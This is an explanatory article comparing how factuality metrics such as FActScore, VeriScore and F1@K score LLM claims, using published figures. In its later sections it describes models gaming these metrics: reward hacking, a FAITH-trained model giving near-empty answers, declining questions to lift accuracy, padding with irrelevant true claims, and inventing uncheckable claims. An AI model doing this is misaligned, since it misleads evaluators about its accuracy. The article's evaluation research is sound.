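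*Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that writes research reports, gives unverifiable claims a weight *w* of 0.25. "Unverifiable" here means the report cites a source whose content the checker can't retrieve. *w* therefore partly reflects how often links break, and there is no reason to expect its right value to match the one for undecidable chatbot claims.

### FActScore

FActScore is a supported-only score. For a response *y* with a set of atomic claims *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, Min and colleagues define:

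*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of claims in *A*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts that it answers. The definition rests on three assumptions:

1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
2. Every claim is equally important.
3. The pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. The assumptions would fail for a debate about economic policy or for an inconsistent source, such as a page of search results.

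The "not-supported" label covers both contradicted and unverifiable claims. A third label, "irrelevant", applies to claims that are unrelated to the prompt or that depend on an earlier false claim. Irrelevant claims also count as failures. The table shows human labels for biographies of 183 people. The last two rows show the score recalculated from the percentages above them.

| | PerplexityAI | ChatGPT | InstructGPT |
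|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 64.9% | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Not supported | 11.1% | 27.5% | 43.2% |
| Irrelevant | 14.8% | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Model declined to answer | 9.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| **FActScore** | **71.5%** | **58.3%** | **42.5%** |
| If declining scored zero | 64.9% | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| If irrelevant claims dropped out | 85.4% | 64.5% | 49.5% |

ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT halves if declining to answer scores zero. PerplexityAI gains the most if irrelevant claims don't count, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. These choices matter about as much as how unverifiable claims are treated, and readers can't tell from the name "FActScore" which ones were made.

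### F1@K in SAFE and VeriScore

A model can get a high FActScore by making a few safe claims. SAFE, the search-based metric whose odd "claims" appeared earlier, tries to prevent this by also rewarding quantity. It discards irrelevant claims and labels the rest supported or not. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FASTFACT*, set out its formula. If a response has *S* supported claims out of *T*:

- Precision: *P* = *S* / *T*
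- Recall: *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In F1@K, *K* is the number of supported claims that an ideal answer would contain. Precision is the supported-only score, and recall depends only on *S*. F1@K would therefore stay the same if every contradicted claim in a response became unverifiable.

The choice of *K* can decide which response scores higher. Suppose one response makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 30, of which 20 are supported. With *K* = 10, the shorter response scores 1.0 and the longer one 0.8. With *K* = 20, the shorter response's recall is only 0.5, so its score falls to 0.67, while the longer one still scores 0.8.

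VeriScore uses the same formula, but extracts only claims that it considers verifiable. It gives a response with no supported claims a score of 0, and averages over the responses in each domain. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models made per response, which was 26 for biographies and 4 for FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers. On FreshQA, GPT-4o had a higher share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% versus 72.7%) but a lower VeriScore. It made 3.4 claims per response, below *K*, while Haiku made 5.5. Song and colleagues note that GPT-4o's answers were short and to the point, which is reasonable for short questions.

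Because *K* comes from the models under test, adding a model to the comparison can change every model's score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that such changes moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. Researchers also define *K* differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the verifier, sets *K* to the median number of *supported* claims, which makes full recall easier to reach. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls *K* "semi-arbitrary" and instead reports the number of supported claims alongside precision.

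Wan and colleagues also object that a model can keep adding trivial facts after it reaches *K* without penalty. Their version lowers recall when *S* is above or below a target, *K*′, which annotators set for each response by counting its valid claims. This removes the reward for padding, but a response with three valid claims, all supported, now gets a perfect score. The metric therefore no longer rewards thoroughness, which was the reason for adding recall.

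### The three scores on real counts

In Song and colleagues' human labels, 176 of 320 claims were supported, 9 were contradicted and 135 were unverifiable (including the 7 with conflicting evidence). These labels give a score of 55% if only supported claims count, and 97% if unverifiable claims count too.

| Claims | Supported-only | Not-contradicted | Decided-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore's human labels | 55% | 97% | 95% |
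| LLMpedia, checked against Wikipedia | 68% | 99% | 98% |
| LLMpedia, subjects absent from Wikipedia, checked against other websites | 58% | 99% | 99% |

The other two rows come from LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that Saeed and Razniewski had language models write from memory. The project started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush. Each article's links supplied new subjects, after filters removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer". GPT-5 mini wrote about a million of the articles this way.

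GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, extracts up to 10 claims from each article. A program then looks up the article's subject by name in Wikipedia, or on up to three pages from a list of 133 approved web domains, and the same model gives the verdicts. In a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5 mini articles, Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. In the articles on those subjects, an average of 68.4% of claims were rated supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient.

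Saeed and Razniewski define all three rates and also report a decided-only score of 97.1%, which they call precision. This is lower than 68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2), or 98.3%, because they calculate precision for each article and then take the mean, which gives extra weight to articles with few decided claims. Suppose one article has 10 supported claims, and another has 1 supported, 1 refuted and 8 insufficient. The mean of their precisions, 100% and 50%, is 75%, but pooling the claims gives 11/12, or 92%.

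The abstract contrasts the 68.4% with GPT-5 mini's score of about 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The two numbers measure different things, because every MMLU question has an answer key and none is unverifiable. The decided-only score would be the closer comparison, and it is higher than the MMLU score. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the gap between the 68.4% and the MMLU score to missing evidence rather than to false claims.

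The human check described earlier supports the broad picture but not the exact refuted rate. The annotator disagreed with 4 of 33 "supported" verdicts. Saeed and Razniewski argue that such disagreements largely cancel out, but that applies to a sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the encyclopedia itself, supported claims outnumber refuted ones by more than 50 to 1. If one of those four claims was really contradicted, an error rate of 1 in 33 across the encyclopedia's supported claims would move about 2 percentage points of all claims from supported to refuted, nearly tripling the refuted rate.

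They also had the annotator check 30 verdicts based on other websites, 10 for each label. The annotator labelled 13 claims supported, 7 refuted and 10 insufficient. The paper reports 93.3% agreement on the supported verdicts, which is impossible with 10 claims, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

These percentages also leave out subjects for which the search found no usable evidence. Among 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia, 122 had none. If all claims about those 122 counted as unverifiable, the supported-only score for the 433 subjects would fall from 58% to about 41%.

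### How the source's coverage affects each score

Suppose a share *q* of a model's claims are true. The evidence supports a true claim with probability *m* and contradicts a false one with probability *d*, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The expected scores are then:

- Supported-only: *qm*
- Not-contradicted: 1 − (1 − *q*)*d*
- Decided-only: *qm* / [*qm* + (1 − *q*)*d*]

The table keeps the true share at 80% and changes only the evidence.

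| Evidence | *m* | *d* | Supported-only | Not-contradicted | Decided-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 72% | 82% | 80% |
| Thin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Thin, and rarely contradicts false claims | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40% | 98% | 95% |

Thinner evidence lowers the supported-only score and raises the not-contradicted score. With no evidence, they would be 0% and 100%. The decided-only score is right only if the evidence settles true and false claims equally often, which it probably doesn't. A source may contradict a wrong date by giving the real one, but few articles deny events that a chatbot invented. The last row is fairly close to VeriScore's 55%, 97% and 95%, so a decided-only score of 95% is possible even when one claim in five is false.

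If the verdicts are correct, the share of claims that are true lies between the supported-only and not-contradicted scores, because the unverifiable claims could all be false or all be true. For VeriScore's sample, the range is 55% to 97%. Further searching may not narrow the range much. Song and colleagues rechecked 15 inconclusive claims by reading full web pages and running more searches. They confirmed one and found weak evidence against another. Two were too vague to check, and the other 11 remained unsettled.

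LLMpedia shows the effect of coverage on a large scale. Two links away from the starting article, Wikipedia covered 92% of the sampled subjects and supported 85% of the claims about the subjects it covered. Six links away, those figures were 51% and 56%. The refuted rate stayed at about 1%, so the not-contradicted score barely moved. A reader could conclude from the supported-only scores that GPT-5 mini makes far more mistakes about obscure subjects, or from the not-contradicted scores that it makes no more than usual. The data can't show which conclusion is right, because nobody knows how many of the unverifiable claims are true.

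FActScore has the same ambiguity. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Some of that fall surely reflects lower accuracy, since Min and colleagues found few of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people confirmed elsewhere on the web. But obscure people also tend to have shorter Wikipedia pages, which may leave more true claims unsupported.

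Changing the source can matter more than changing the model. Amatya and colleagues tested five training methods meant to make models more factual. They checked biographies against web search results, then against each person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia as the source, supported-only scores fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote full-length answers, and their ranking changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims the web results had supported.

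Some rankings stay the same when the source changes. Saeed and Razniewski compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects.

| Evidence | LLMpedia: supported / refuted | Grokipedia: supported / refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 86.0% / 0.8% | 79.1% / 1.8% |
| Other websites | 76.3% / 0.7% | 73.4% / 1.7% |

LLMpedia has more supported claims and fewer refuted ones on both sources, so it leads for every value of *w*.

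### What each score rewards

All three scores reward caution about details. A source that dates the Halden Bridge's opening to 1934 supports "The Halden Bridge opened in the 1930s" but contradicts "The Halden Bridge opened in 1932". The scores differ on evaluative claims, such as "The Halden Bridge is a landmark of its era". These usually end up unverifiable, which lowers a supported-only score and raises a not-contradicted one.

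A judge prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instructs the judge not to count a detail as a hallucination just because the reference answer lacks it. A "wrong-but-vague" answer doesn't count as one either, unless it contradicts the reference or includes a specific false detail. This is close to not-contradicted scoring. It suits a one-line reference answer, which can't list every true detail, but a model could score well by giving only vague answers.

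Suppose a chatbot invents a bridge and writes ten claims about it, and the search finds nothing relevant. The not-contradicted score is 100%, the supported-only score is 0%, and the decided-only score is undefined because *s* + *r* is zero. Ten true claims about a real bridge that nobody has written about online would get the same results. The not-contradicted score is the most dangerous here, since a model could raise it by making things up about subjects that no source covers. The supported-only score instead encourages a model to stick to famous subjects and well-known facts.

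A model can say less without lowering its FActScore, because the metric ignores prompts the model declines to answer and has no minimum length. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't explain how she became queen. They also found that Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two early open models, both scored around 40%, although Vicuna's biographies averaged 46 claims and Alpaca's only 17.

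In an extreme case that Amatya and colleagues found, a model trained with a method called FAITH answered biography prompts so briefly that it averaged 0.6 claims per response. It had the highest supported-only score of all the models (37%, against 35% for the untrained model), but its recall was 2%. On a set of more general instructions, its score was 10% because VeriScore gives zero to responses without claims. Excluding those responses would have raised the score to 78%.

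Leaving declined questions out of the denominator has a similar effect on short-question scores. Another method, FLAME, raised accuracy on *attempted* questions from 18% to 22%, but the model declined more questions and overall accuracy stayed at about 3%. A decided-only score can rise in the same way if a model replaces checkable false claims with uncheckable ones.

A model can also raise a supported-only score by adding true but irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered scores by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that wrote full-length answers. Amatya and colleagues warn that training on such a score invites "reward hacking", in which a model learns to raise its score instead of doing the task. One method, FactGRPO, uses a reward that increases with the number of irrelevant true claims. But only 36% of its biographies contained such claims, the lowest rate among the models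 that wrote full-length answers, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to add them for a higher reward.

### Choosing a score

The supported-only score makes most sense when readers must be able to trace every statement to a source, as in an encyclopedia or a medical leaflet, where an unsourced claim is a problem even if it is true. The score also avoids the difficult distinction between contradicted and unverifiable claims. Wan and colleagues' verifier matched human labels on 85% of claims when it had to choose the exact label, and on 93% when "refuted", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" counted as one label. On biographies, merging those labels raised agreement from 69% to 88%.

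The weakness of supported-only scoring is that it treats a failed search as an error by the writer. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A supported-only score is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how much is true.

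The not-contradicted score is useful for finding demonstrably false claims. An editor deciding which sentences need a correction rather than a citation wants to know *r*. But "3% contradicted" expresses the same result as "97% not contradicted", and readers are much less likely to mistake it for a measure of accuracy.

The decided-only score is the most appealing of the three for comparing subjects with different amounts of coverage, because it doesn't automatically fall when evidence is scarce. But it is unstable when few claims are contradicted, and VeriScore's 95% is based on only 9 contradicted claims. If the 7 conflicting claims also counted as contradicted, the score would drop to 92%. The comparison also assumes that the sources are as likely to contradict a false claim as to support a true one, and the studies here provide no evidence for that.

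Evaluators who publish all three rates don't have to choose between these scores, because readers can calculate any of them or apply their own *w*. This requires no extra verification when the verifier already returns three labels. *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a system for correcting generated text, partly does this by reporting how many claims have any supporting or contradicting evidence, in addition to precision and F1@K.

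The rates still need some context. Min and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model declines to answer and how many claims it makes, and Amatya and colleagues would add a score that excludes irrelevant claims. Reports should also state the evidence source and the claim extractor. The extractor matters because even *N* isn't fixed. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.
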